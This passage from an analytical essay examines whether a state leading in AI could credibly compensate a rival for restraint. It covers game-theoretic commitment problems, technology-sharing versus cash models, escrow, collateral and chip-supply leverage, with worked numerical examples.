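where B is the total to be divided, M₁ is what the payer could secure by its own power, and M₂ is what the other state could secure. The left side is the payer's gain in power, which is 35 in the example (from 45 to 80). The right side is what the two states would save by not racing, which is 20. If a year of restraint raised the payer's share only to 60, its gain in power would be 15. It could then credibly offer up to 40, and a deal would be possible.

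How fast the payer gains power matters as well as how much, because the condition compares the savings with the change in a single period. If the same gain took five years instead of one, each year's payment might be enough to make up for that year's change.

The deal can fail even if neither government is greedy or misinformed. Fearon gives the example of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but he calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, though it made Germany more willing to risk war. He also stresses that a declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. China could likewise turn down American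 payments because it expected worse terms later, without expecting an American attack.

Better information would not solve this problem. Powell points to the 1930s, when Britain made repeated concessions while unsure what Hitler wanted. As British leaders learned more, they became convinced that they could not satisfy him, and war became more likely. Similarly, inspectors who confirmed that a payer's lead was growing quickly might make the other state less willing to sign.

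### Concessions that weaken the state that makes them

In an AI deal, the restraining state would itself cause much of the change in power by holding back, whereas Russia was growing stronger in 1914 whatever Germany agreed to. Fearon's closest example to an AI deal is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted Finland to give up tiny islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid.

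Concessions of this kind do not always end in war. Powell discusses a later model by Fearon in which a state gives up territory in small steps, each changing the military balance only slightly. At each step, the stronger side demands as much as the other will give up without a fight. The two sides stay at peace, although the weaker state keeps losing territory. In Powell's version of the model, bargaining breaks down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a large, sudden shift in the balance.

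A state that closed its frontier laboratories and let the staff disperse might lose strength suddenly, as it would by giving up a defensible mountain pass. A state that only paused training would lose strength more slowly.

### Why a promise of equal payments fails

Suppose the restraining state could re-enter the race in any year. If it did so in the first year, it would gain 40 and the payer would lose 80. Both figures halve with every year it stays out, because its engineers leave and its methods go out of date. Each year the payer offers a sum, and the state either takes it and stays out for that year or re-enters for good. Money in later years counts as much as money now.

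A payment of 8 a year for eight years totals 64. The recipient would get more than 40 and the payer would spend less than 80, so both would sign if a court could enforce the contract.

Without a court to enforce the deal, the payer would stop paying in the fourth year, when it would lose only 10 from the recipient's re-entry. If it paid 8 that year, it would still stop in the fifth, because it would rather lose 5 to re-entry than pay another 8. It would then have lost 13 rather than 10. In the third year it still does better to pay, because paying 8 that year and losing 10 the next comes to less than the 20 it would lose if the recipient re-entered at once. The recipient can therefore expect 24 from three years of payments and 5 from a late re-entry, or 29 in all, so it refuses the deal and takes the 40 it can get immediately.

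A payment that falls as the threat fades can last. Suppose the payer offers 30 in the first year and half as much in each following year.

| Year | Value of re-entry to the recipient | Cost of re-entry to the payer | Payment that year | Total of that payment and all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 3.75 | 7.5 |

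In every year, the recipient gains more from the remaining payments than it would from re-entry, and the payer loses less by making them than it would if the recipient re-entered, so neither has a reason to break the deal. But the payer has to pay half of the total in the first year and seven-eighths within three years.

The payer may not be able to raise so much so soon. Suppose the threat fell by nine-tenths a year instead of half, and the payer could raise at most 30 in the first year. By the second year, re-entry would cost the payer only 8, so it would pay at most 8 more. The recipient would get at most 38 by holding back and 40 by re-entering immediately, so it would re-enter. A rapid loss of leverage can therefore prevent any deal, as Powell's condition predicts.

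These rates of decline are only assumptions, and a threat that faded more slowly would give the payer a longer-lasting reason to pay.

### Payments that need to rise while the threat falls

As the recipient loses leverage, it also loses more income by holding back. In the earlier example of 20 percent growth, a state of the payer's size with a 30 percent chance of success needed a payment of 5.4 units in the first year and 149 in the tenth. If its threat halved every year, by year ten the payer would face about 1/500 of the original threat but owe nearly 28 times the original payment.

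Payments set as a share of the payer's extra output would keep up with the recipient's losses, but they would be largest when the payer has the least reason to make them. A promise of payments that shrink over time is easier to believe, but it soon leaves the recipient with much less than it has lost.

Paying in advance would avoid this conflict if the payer could afford it. At 20 percent growth, the equal state would lose about 600 units over ten years, five times what the payer produces in the first year. A state one-twentieth the size with the same chance of success would lose 30 units, or a quarter of the payer's first-year output, which is still more than most governments would consider spending.

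If AI raised growth only to 3.5 percent, the small state's losses over the ten years would equal 1.4 percent of the payer's first-year output. A rich government could afford to pay that at the start, but it would then have to trust the recipient to stay out. Paying in advance is therefore most practical when the recipient is a smaller state and AI adds modestly to growth.

### Worse off than before the deal

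If the payments stopped, a recipient that had come to rely on them would suffer other losses besides falling behind in AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that suddenly withdrawing benefits could leave countries more vulnerable and dependent than they were before. A country that expected free use of a foreign model might run its tax office and clinics on it, close its own laboratories and let its engineers move abroad. If the payer then withdrew the model, the country would lose services that had worked before the deal.

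Suppose the recipient in the worked example also receives access to the payer's models, and losing that access in the fourth year would leave it 10 worse off. Re-entry is worth only 5 by then, so the recipient would be 5 worse off if it re-entered and lost access than if it kept access and received no money. The payer could therefore stop its payments without provoking re-entry. It could even demand concessions worth up to 5 in return for continued access.

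Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could use such dependence to threaten other states with losing access unless they adopted certain policies. They compare this to how countries that control oil or financial infrastructure already extract concessions. A leading state could also create the dependence by restricting trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offering to ease the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly protected its lead.

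Cash creates less dependence than access to AI, because a government can save some of it and spend the rest with any supplier. Free models that a country can download and run on its own computers also reduce dependence, since the payer cannot switch them off. Dennis and colleagues noted in early 2025 that most of the world could use free models nearly as capable as the best ones. This protection would weaken if the best models became much more capable than the free ones.

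### Could a very rich payer afford to be generous?

A payer that became much richer might keep its promise because the money no longer mattered to it. If it produces 100 units a year and has promised 8, the payment takes 8 percent of its output, but that share falls to 0.08 percent if its economy grows a hundredfold. A government that cared only a little about its reputation, or about people abroad, might pay that without much argument. Rich countries now give 0.33 percent of their income in aid, and at that rate this payer would give 33 units a year, more than the 8 it promised.

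The payer may lose its fear long before it is rich enough to keep paying without expecting anything in return. If it is willing to give away 0.1 percent of its output, it will cover a payment of 8 only once its output reaches 8,000. Starting from 100 and growing 20 percent a year, it would take about 24 years to get there, but in the worked example fear stops sustaining the payments in the fourth year. For about two decades in between, the payer would have little reason to pay. If its economy doubled every year, that gap would last only about three years, so the argument that a richer payer will keep paying is stronger when growth is faster.

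A fixed sum becomes cheap in this way, but 24 percent of output remains just as large a part of the payer's economy however rich it becomes. The recipient can therefore rely on generosity only if it accepts a small share of the payer's wealth. A small share might be enough for a country that mainly wants higher living standards. Once the payer produced 10,000 units a year, 1 percent of its output would be 100 units, as much as its whole economy produced at the start. But a country that wanted to remain the payer's equal would still have fallen far behind.

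Governments also break promises they can easily afford to keep. The fuel oil that the United States promised North Korea cost a tiny part of American output, but deliveries often came late. Powell shows how a government can gain from a conflict that harms its country, if the conflict helps it stay in power. Suppose keeping a deal leaves the country with 100 and breaking it leaves 90, but the government's chance of staying in office is 50 percent if it keeps the deal and 60 percent if it doesn't. A government that values only what the country gains while it governs can expect 50 from keeping the deal and 54 from breaking it, so it breaks the deal. A candidate could easily campaign against payments to a rival, and the United States would hold six presidential elections in 24 years.

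Concern for its reputation may stop restraining the payer when the recipient most needs that protection. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. A state that had fallen far enough behind in AI could not retaliate either, so it would depend on other countries to punish the payer for stopping.

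*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's work to superintelligence, expects the punishment for breaking a treaty to be weak. A country that breaks a treaty can lose trade and military partners, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could constrain it, could ignore those losses. The essay gives a more than 50 percent chance that a country building superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. That figure is a personal judgement. A payer that still needed foreign chips, customers or allies would have more reason to protect its reputation.

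Extreme power also makes a promise easier to break. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein points out that conflict does less harm to the stronger side as the gap in power widens, until models of bargaining no longer apply. People do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Goldstein is writing about conflict between humans and AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to states. If the payer did not fear the other state and did not find the payments expensive, a little goodwill would be enough to keep it paying and a little hostility would be enough to make it stop. A small, friendly country could reasonably rely on that goodwill for a modest sum. China would take a much larger risk, since many American politicians already regard it as an adversary.

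### Attacking before it is too late

A state that expects to decline may use its strength while it still has some. In Fearon's model, it attacks when the power it expects to lose is large compared with its losses from a war. A rival in AI could sabotage training runs or data centres instead of starting a full war.

Powell adds that a state may attack even when power is not shifting, because guarding against a rival costs money every year and a successful attack would end the expense. In his model, if both states are patient, at least one prefers war when the war would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms. In 1953, President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Two states tired of an endless AI race could reason the same way, although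 a war between nuclear powers would probably destroy far more than they spend on AI.

A state that is able to attack the payer would also demand more in return for restraint. If sabotage would be worth 50 to the restraining state in the first year of the worked example, that state would reject any deal worth less than 50, whereas it would otherwise have accepted 40. It would still accept the falling schedule, which is worth 60. The threat of sabotage might also outlast the threat of re-entry, because a state with outdated models could still damage the payer's data centres. That would give the payer a reason to keep paying, at least until its defences improved.

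*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a country has a strong self-interested reason to attack a rival before the rival reaches superintelligence, because if it waited, its independence would depend on the rival's goodwill. The essay also argues that other states could accept the rival's success if the rival could guarantee that it would share the new wealth and not dominate them. They would much prefer this to risking nuclear war, but they have no way to be sure that the rival would keep such a promise.

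Others doubt that states would attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, responds to the sabotage strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Nor would either know when to strike, because intelligence about the other's progress would be unreliable and there would be no obvious threshold of danger. If both threatened to attack anyway, they would be so nervous about each other that a misunderstanding could start a war.

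Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, power would shift slowly enough for the two sides to adjust their bargain, and Powell's condition would be less likely to rule out a deal. But Mazarr's alternative to sabotage includes continued investment, so that neither side falls decisively behind. A state that accepted payment to stop would give up that protection.

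*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. The science fiction point is weaker now that the American and Chinese presidents have agreed to hold talks on superintelligence. A government that dismisses superintelligence could also sell its restraint too cheaply, because it would not expect to need its own programme later.

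An imperfect promise might be enough to prevent an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it against them, a believable promise would be difficult to make and might require technical breakthroughs. It is more realistic, according to the paper, that they would remain uncertain, and reassurance could then keep their fears below the level that leads to war.

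Suppose a state would lose 60 by attacking and 100 if the payer came to dominate it. It would attack only if it thought domination was more than 60 percent likely. Assurances that reduced its estimate from 70 to 50 percent would prevent the attack, even though the state still had serious doubts.

The same assurances would do less to secure restraint than to prevent an attack. A state that decides not to attack can keep its own AI programme in case the payer breaks its word, but a state that sells its restraint gives up some of that protection. Any doubts it still has also raise the sum the payer has to promise, and a larger promise is harder to believe.

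Fearon describes how a European state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, which gave them less reason to attack before it grew stronger. Yearly payments offer weaker protection because the payer can stop them. To reassure its rival in the same way, the payer would have to hand over something that made the rival stronger and that the payer could not easily take back.

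## When does sharing technology hold where cash does not?

A state that learns how a technology works keeps that knowledge after a deal ends. If the leading state shares its older discoveries as it makes new ones, its rival remains able to re-enter the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working draft dated July 2022 and labelled preliminary, tests this idea with a mathematical model. According to its abstract, sharing technology can work when the leader cannot credibly promise to pay its rival. The draft also describes cases where only cash works.

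### A race with an unknown finish line

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. In a deal, the leader would be the paying state and the laggard the restraining state. Each holds a number of AI discoveries, and the gap is how many more the leader holds. Each discovery builds on the one before, so a laggard working alone has to repeat the leader's steps in order.

In each period, each state decides whether to do research. A period of research costs 1 and may produce one discovery. Research may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system or its misuse by terrorists, which harms both states whichever caused it. The laggard avoids this risk when it receives a discovery from the leader, because the leader has already tested it.

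One of the discoveries will be transformative AI, but neither state knows how many discoveries away it is. The competition ends when one state reaches it. In every later period, that state receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

Ordinary discoveries also bring income. If each earns 0.9 per period, a state that holds one alone gets all of that income, and two states that both hold it get 0.45 each. A leader with seven discoveries therefore earns 4.05 per period, and a laggard with five of the same seven earns 2.25.

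Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. For example, a leader that is two discoveries ahead hands over its sixth when it makes its eighth, so the gap stays at two. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. If the leader keeps back a discovery it should have shared, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and each state competes for as long as it finds research worthwhile. Game theorists call this punishment a grim trigger.

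### How far behind should the laggard be?

In the draft's main example, research succeeds 40 percent of the time, and each discovery that extends the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. Each state loses an average of 0.25 per period to failures for every state that does research. The winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Both states value income next period at 95 percent of the same income today, so 1 per period forever, starting next period, is worth 19 now.

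A laggard with no hope of winning would still do research under these conditions. Each period of research costs it 1.25, including the harm it may do to itself. It has a 40 percent chance of making a discovery that adds 0.45 per period, which is worth 8.55 today, so research brings in 3.42 on average. If each discovery added only 0.3 per period, research would bring in 1.14, less than it cost, and the laggard would drop out once it fell far enough behind.

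Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. They also use the term when the laggard would keep going but the leader, wanting to avoid the laggard's failures, is willing to share at any distance. The example would fit this second case if average failure costs were about 0.45 instead of 0.25.

With the original values, a deal holds when the gap is 2 but fails when it is 1 or when it is 3 or more. This is the draft's "Goldilocks effect". The table shows why, using payoffs calculated from the model's assumptions. The payoffs are in units of the cost of one period's research and exclude income from discoveries the states already hold. The leader chooses just after a new discovery.

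| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses and races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | The laggard breaks the deal |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | The deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | The leader breaks the deal |

A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader and avoiding the loser's penalty. At a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers not to share its discoveries. The deal holds at a gap of two. The laggard's expected payoff is still negative, since it expects to lose in the end, but it accepts because racing would leave it worse off.

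The deal at a gap of 2 is also fragile. The leader does only about 3 percent better by sharing than by refusing. If each ordinary discovery were worth 1.1 per period instead of 0.9, no gap would suit both sides. This is discouraging for AI, because models have valuable uses long before transformative AI.

Higher stakes can make agreement easier. If the harm from losing the race were 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse at every gap because it would have less to fear from losing. Stafford and Trager find that the Goldilocks effect appears when the stakes are high, discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to be transformative, and ordinary benefits fall in a middle range. They offer no way to convert a gap of two discoveries into months, so the model can't show whether China is the right distance behind the United States.

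### How a cash deal unravels

In another version of the model, the leader pays the laggard in money and shares no knowledge. Each new discovery then widens the gap between them by one. As the gap widens, a race becomes less threatening to the leader, so the most the leader would pay keeps falling.

Suppose the laggard would give up for good once it was five discoveries behind. The leader could then stop paying without consequence. When the laggard is four behind, one more discovery by the leader will end the laggard's income. If the leader succeeds 40 percent of the time, the laggard can expect the payments to last only two or three more periods, so it may prefer to re-enter the race while it still has a chance. A leader that foresees this stops paying when the laggard is four behind. The same reasoning then applies at three and at two, and so on back to the start, so neither side would sign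 the agreement.

This is the same commitment problem that a fast-growing payer has, except that time is measured in discoveries instead of years. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap at two, so the laggard never gets near the point where the leader can safely abandon it.

Cash can still work if discoveries are rare. With a 2 percent chance of success per period, the laggard could expect about 50 more periods of payment even when it was one discovery from the end. Stafford and Trager also find cases where a cash deal holds and a technology deal doesn't. One likely reason is that the leader can adjust a payment to whatever the laggard needs, but permanently loses half the income from each discovery it shares.

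The unravelling also depends on the laggard eventually giving up. In the Goldilocks example it never would, because ordinary discoveries are enough to make its research worthwhile, so the leader always has something to gain by paying it to stop. With the same values, a laggard one discovery behind would need about 5.8 per period to stop, and one very far behind would need about 2.3. If the leader stopped paying, it would lose at least twice what it saved in the first case and about seven times what it saved in the second. Cash should therefore hold at every gap in this example, including those where sharing technology fails, if the two states could adjust the payment as the gap grew.

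Sharing technology has the clearest advantage over cash when a laggard that is far behind would give up, discoveries come quickly, and transformative AI is probably a long way off. If China would keep developing AI for its ordinary benefits however far it fell behind, the case for technology over cash is weaker in the model. But Stafford and Trager note that even then a leader may eventually stop paying in some cases, whereas sharing technology could prevent the race permanently.

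### When one side can hide its work

In the basic model, each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption for one state at a time.

In the first case, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's technology. It could reach transformative AI first if it is lucky, and otherwise it would be no further behind than when the deal began. Until it is ready to break the deal, it cannot openly use discoveries that the leader has not shared, and a failure would reveal its secret research.

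For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. For others, the deal survives without inspections, for example when transformative AI is likely to take many periods or when failures are very likely or costly. The laggard may also see little point in paying for secret research when the leader will hand over the same discoveries later. Some opportunity to cheat might even help, because it could persuade a reluctant laggard to sign.

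In the second extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. It cannot check that it receives one old discovery for every new one, so the leader has to deliver on a fixed schedule. Suppose the leader owes one discovery every three periods and has a 40 percent chance of making one in each period. It will average 1.2 discoveries between deliveries, but about 22 percent of the time it will make none. If this happens often enough, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to give. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader was unlucky or dishonest, and the deal collapses.

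Such a deal can still be worth keeping while it lasts, but the calculations suggest this is true only if discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable, and each has a low chance of being transformative.

Stafford and Trager think secrecy by the leader matters less than it seems, because a leader that wants to earn money from its discoveries has to release products that reveal them. The leader could still approach transformative AI in secret, but the laggard has already given up trying to build it first. This argument is less reassuring if the laggard wants warning of the breakthrough so that it can prepare its defences.

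Secrecy does more damage in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms hold their development to the pace of safety research, because going faster risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each sees the other's internal models only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, but when the danger is high, restraint can last however long the delay is.

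### Which gap should stay constant?

Discoveries would be harder to count in a deal between real states than they are in the model. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular milestones on a schedule.

A rule based on dates keeps the gap in time constant, but the gap in ability may still grow. If the leader's systems doubled in ability every year, a recipient that got everything 18 months late would have systems about a third as capable. If they doubled every four months, its systems would be less than a twentieth as capable. The recipient could receive everything it was promised and still lose most of its power to threaten a return to AI development.

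The model also assumes that a laggard can restart its research after any length of time and succeed as often as before. But a state whose engineers had left might have the leader's papers and be unable to use them. A laggard also needs chips, and for the same gap in knowledge, its threat to restart is stronger if it has more of them. In Gan's example, a follower that needs 12 months to catch a paused leader would need only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

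More chips can also strengthen the threat too much. A restraining state that kept adding chips, as both countries do in Gan's model, might be more tempted to re-enter the race, like the laggard in the table that is only one discovery behind. To keep the threat steady, the two sides would have to monitor chips and staff as well as knowledge.

Some knowledge will probably spread without a deal, which could help a cash agreement last. In Gan's calibration, the follower closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month by learning from the leader. At that rate, if the leader advanced steadily and the follower did no research of its own but could still absorb what leaked, the gap would settle at about nine months of the leader's progress. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, the gap keeps growing under a cash deal. However, the 10.6 percent rate is not a measurement, and a leader could try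 to reduce it through secrecy and export controls.

A leader might even choose to let the gap close. In one outcome of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm in front slows down or stops until its rival catches up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research, without either paying the other. This can happen only when disaster is likely enough to make restraint better for both than a permanent race, and when safety research is not too far behind. At moderate levels of danger, a permanent race is also possible, because a firm gains little by waiting for a rival that will never slow down. In one example, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races such a rival and 0.3396 if it first lets the rival catch up. The model is about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

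Adding a third state would complicate the exchange of technology. The laggard could sell what it received to another country, which would move closer to the frontier without having promised anything. A third competitor near the front could also force the leader to keep racing whatever the laggard did. Stafford and Trager leave cases with more than two states to later work.

The end of the game matters most for benefit sharing. The leader does not share its final discovery, and after transformative AI neither state can act again, so the laggard cannot object, attack or renegotiate. The laggard gets a share of the technology made along the way but none of what transformative AI produces. In the numerical example, the deal lasts 25 periods on average, after which the laggard loses 4 per period for ever. Sharing technology beforehand cannot make a promise to share the final gains believable,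 because the leader would have to keep that promise after the laggard's threat to resume research had stopped mattering.

### Could catching up make a rival more dangerous?

A technology deal usually leaves the laggard closer to the leader than a cash deal would. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, preliminary draft, November 2022), whether this makes the world safer depends on how hostile the two states are and how useful the laggard's existing technology is. The paper models two states that must decide when to use a dangerous technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker but safer version, or use the most powerful version it has. The first to use it successfully wins, but a failed attempt may cause a disaster for both.

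A frustrated laggard may gamble on a dangerous system. Suppose its best system has a 3 percent chance of winning the contest and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would be a loss of 100 for each side. If the laggard does nothing, it will certainly lose the contest, which it counts as a loss of 90. Using the system reduces its expected loss to about 88, so it takes the risk. If it counted losing the contest as a loss of only 70, using the system would raise its expected loss to about 71, and it would wait.

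Helping the first laggard catch up could make everyone safer. With better knowledge, it could use an equally powerful system at much lower risk, perhaps 1 percent, and it would have a reasonable chance of winning without gambling. But the second laggard was not going to use its system at all, so if it caught up, it might start competing and raise the danger. Similarly, a laggard whose technology was too poor to be worth trying could become reckless as that technology improved.

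Stafford and colleagues conclude that narrowing the gap reduces danger when hostility is high and the laggard is already capable, but increases it when hostility or the laggard's capability is lower. At very low hostility, both states may wait until the technology is safe. In a three-state version, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a single leader or a three-way tie.

Keeping the gap constant helps both states believe in the deal, but these results suggest it might also hold a hostile and capable laggard at the distance where it would be most reckless if the deal broke down. The danger is lower while the deal lasts, because the laggard uses only technology that the leader has tested. A paying state should therefore consider both whether its rival would sign and how it would behave after a breach.

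Sharing safety knowledge can also make a disaster more likely. In one example by Stafford and colleagues, both states use their most powerful systems when the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits and the laggard uses only a safer version if it catches up. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 22 percent to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start using systems they had previously avoided. Further safety improvements would then lower it. *The IAEA Solution* rules out this problem by assuming that technology received from the leader carries no risk of failure.

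A deal would also reveal how far apart the two states were. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn the gap is wide, but cut safety drastically when they learn it is narrow. They also find that openness usually reduces overall risk, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. A handover of research could therefore be dangerous if it showed two close rivals that either might win.

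### Is access through an interface technology or cash?

A company can let foreign customers send requests to a model on its own computers and receive the answers through an application programming interface (API). Stafford and Trager mention this in a footnote as another way to compensate the laggard without sharing the knowledge behind the technology. For their argument, that makes API access closer to cash.

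Whether sharing technology holds where cash does not depends mainly on what the recipient still has after the payer cuts it off. A state that received training methods can keep using them if it has the chips and people, but a state that used a hosted model loses the service at once and may know little more about building a replacement than before. The second state's threat to re-enter AI development will have weakened much as it would under a cash deal.

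Engineers can keep the code and answers they get from a hosted model even after access ends. To that extent, access is like shared technology, and it may preserve some of the recipient's threat. But a payer that wants restraint has good reason to limit this help, for example by blocking requests that involve AI research.

Justen suggests offering China older generations of American models. China's access would improve each time America's did, so the gap in access would look constant. But if the models stayed on American computers, China would keep falling further behind in its ability to build its own.

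A model that the recipient can download falls between the two. Engineers can study and adapt it, even after a breach. But they do not necessarily learn how to train its successor, so the model becomes less useful for re-entry as the frontier advances. To preserve the threat of re-entry, the payer would have to hand over newer models regularly, along with enough knowledge for the recipient to build the next one itself. A government paying its rival not to develop frontier AI would find that difficult.

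## What could bind the payer in advance?

A payer that expects to be tempted to break the deal later can limit its choices now, while it still wants the deal. It can hand over benefits it cannot take back, give someone else the power to punish it, or slow the growth that will create the temptation. How well each measure works depends on how much the payer would lose by breaking it after becoming much stronger.

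Much depends on the form the benefits take. The table begins with those that the payer could take back most easily.

| What the payer provides | How it could take it back | What the recipient would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the payer's computers | Switch it off within minutes | Answers and code it had already received |
| Yearly cash | Stop sending it | Earlier payments |
| Shares in AI companies | Freeze them, tax the profits or force a sale | Past dividends, and perhaps a legal claim |
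| Chips housed outside the payer's territory | Disable them remotely or seize them | The chips, if the host can keep them running |
| A lump sum | Freeze any part still in foreign banks | Whatever it had spent or moved home |
| Model weights, the files that contain a trained model | Almost impossible once the recipient has copies | A working model that slowly becomes outdated |

The transfers that are hardest to reverse have other drawbacks. Model weights could help the recipient rebuild the programme it had closed, and a lump sum leaves the payer with nothing to withhold if the recipient cheats.

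### Payment in advance and escrow

In the earlier example, re-entry was worth 40 to the recipient in the first year, and its value halved each year after that. A promise of 8 a year for eight years failed because the payer would stop paying in the fourth year. If the payer handed over all 64 at the start, the recipient could keep the money and still re-enter for another 40.

Escrow, in which a neutral custodian holds the money, could solve both problems. The custodian would release 8 each year as long as inspectors confirmed that the recipient was holding back. The payer would save nothing by stopping, because it would already have handed over the money. If the recipient re-entered in the first year, it would gain 40 but lose 64. In the second year, it would gain 20 but lose 56. The deal would hold if both sides trusted the custodian and the payer could raise 64 at the start.

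If the remaining money went back to the payer after a breach by the recipient, the payer would have a reason to accuse the recipient falsely. Sending the money to a charity that neither side controlled would remove that reason.

Hostile states have used escrow before. In January 1981 the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. The bank released the money once 52 American hostages had left Iran. Iran also set aside $1 billion in a Dutch bank to pay American claims, and promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It let the balance fall below that level in 1992, and a tribunal ruled in 2000 that it had broken its promise. The exchange of money for hostages took a day, but a deal on AI would need a deposit maintained over time, like the one Iran stopped topping up.

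The deposit would also have to grow as the payments do, because the payer cannot deposit wealth it has not yet earned. At 20 percent growth, the equal state with a 30 percent chance of success needed 5.4 units in the first year and 149 in the tenth. A deposit of 10 units would cover the first payment nearly twice over, but less than 7 percent of the tenth. Even if the custodian invested it in assets that grew as fast as the payer's economy, it would reach only 62 units.

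### Collateral that the payer can still use

A custodian could instead hold collateral, which the payer would lose if it broke its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines this as a way for the United States to guarantee that it would not use AI to dominate its adversaries. If the custodian had to return the collateral on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. An amount that would hurt to lose today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. And a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might take the collateral back by force.

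AI chips could avoid the problem of the return date. The United States could house many of its chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely for ordinary work. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

The payer would have to keep sending new computing equipment abroad. If it housed a fifth of its computing power at a foreign site, then doubled its total every year without adding to that site, the share at risk would fall to 10 percent after one year and 2.5 percent after three. The host would also need to be willing to destroy very valuable equipment and anger a superpower because that superpower had stopped paying another state.

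*Demonstrating Restraint* gives a reason to doubt that a payer could win trust by making a large, unconditional payment at the start. A state that planned to break its promise later would make the same payment, because it would gain even more than an honest payer from the extra time. Collateral would deter a breach only if the payer stood to lose more than it would gain by breaking its promise.

### Shares and money held abroad

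Shares in AI companies would rise in value with AI profits, so they would keep up with the payer's growth better than a fixed sum would. A state that holds back on AI could own them through a fund in a third country, outside the jurisdiction of the payer's courts. But the 2022 freeze of Russia's reserves suggests this would offer limited protection.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, about half the total. Russia had spread the money across several countries and currencies, but those countries acted together. Much of the frozen money was at Euroclear, a company in Belgium that holds securities for investors. Russia could still use the gold it kept at home. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and repay the loans with income from the frozen assets.

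A state that received American shares could lose them in the same way, even if it kept them in Europe. If it kept them somewhere beyond American influence, the United States could still block the dividends, as it could block a windfall payment. But America's allies froze the reserves in response to an invasion, and they might refuse to help if the United States only wanted to escape a debt, especially if they held similar shares themselves.

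The freeze also shows how little collateral can achieve. Russia lost access to about half of its reserves and kept fighting. It may not have expected to lose so much, so this is weak evidence about a penalty that both sides agree on in advance. But a government that cares enough about its aim will accept a very large financial loss.

### Control over chipmaking

A payer that depends on foreign suppliers could lose access to them, as well as money, if it broke its word. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) identifies several chokepoints in AI's supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could promise to cut off a payer that broke its word. Such a payer would keep its existing chips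 but struggle to get new ones.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that countries could use a threat of this kind to get the leading country's model weights, but that the threat is less likely if the leader is a coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain. MIRI wants such a coalition because it could deter outsiders from building superintelligence. The same control over chips would leave outsiders with little power to make the coalition keep its promises.

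The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan also rely on American military protection, so China could hardly count on them to punish the United States. China has its own bottleneck in rare earths, a group of metals used in cars, electronics and weapons. It restricted their export in 2025, and that autumn China and the United States suspended several of their trade measures for a year. China would keep this leverage even if it closed its frontier AI laboratories.

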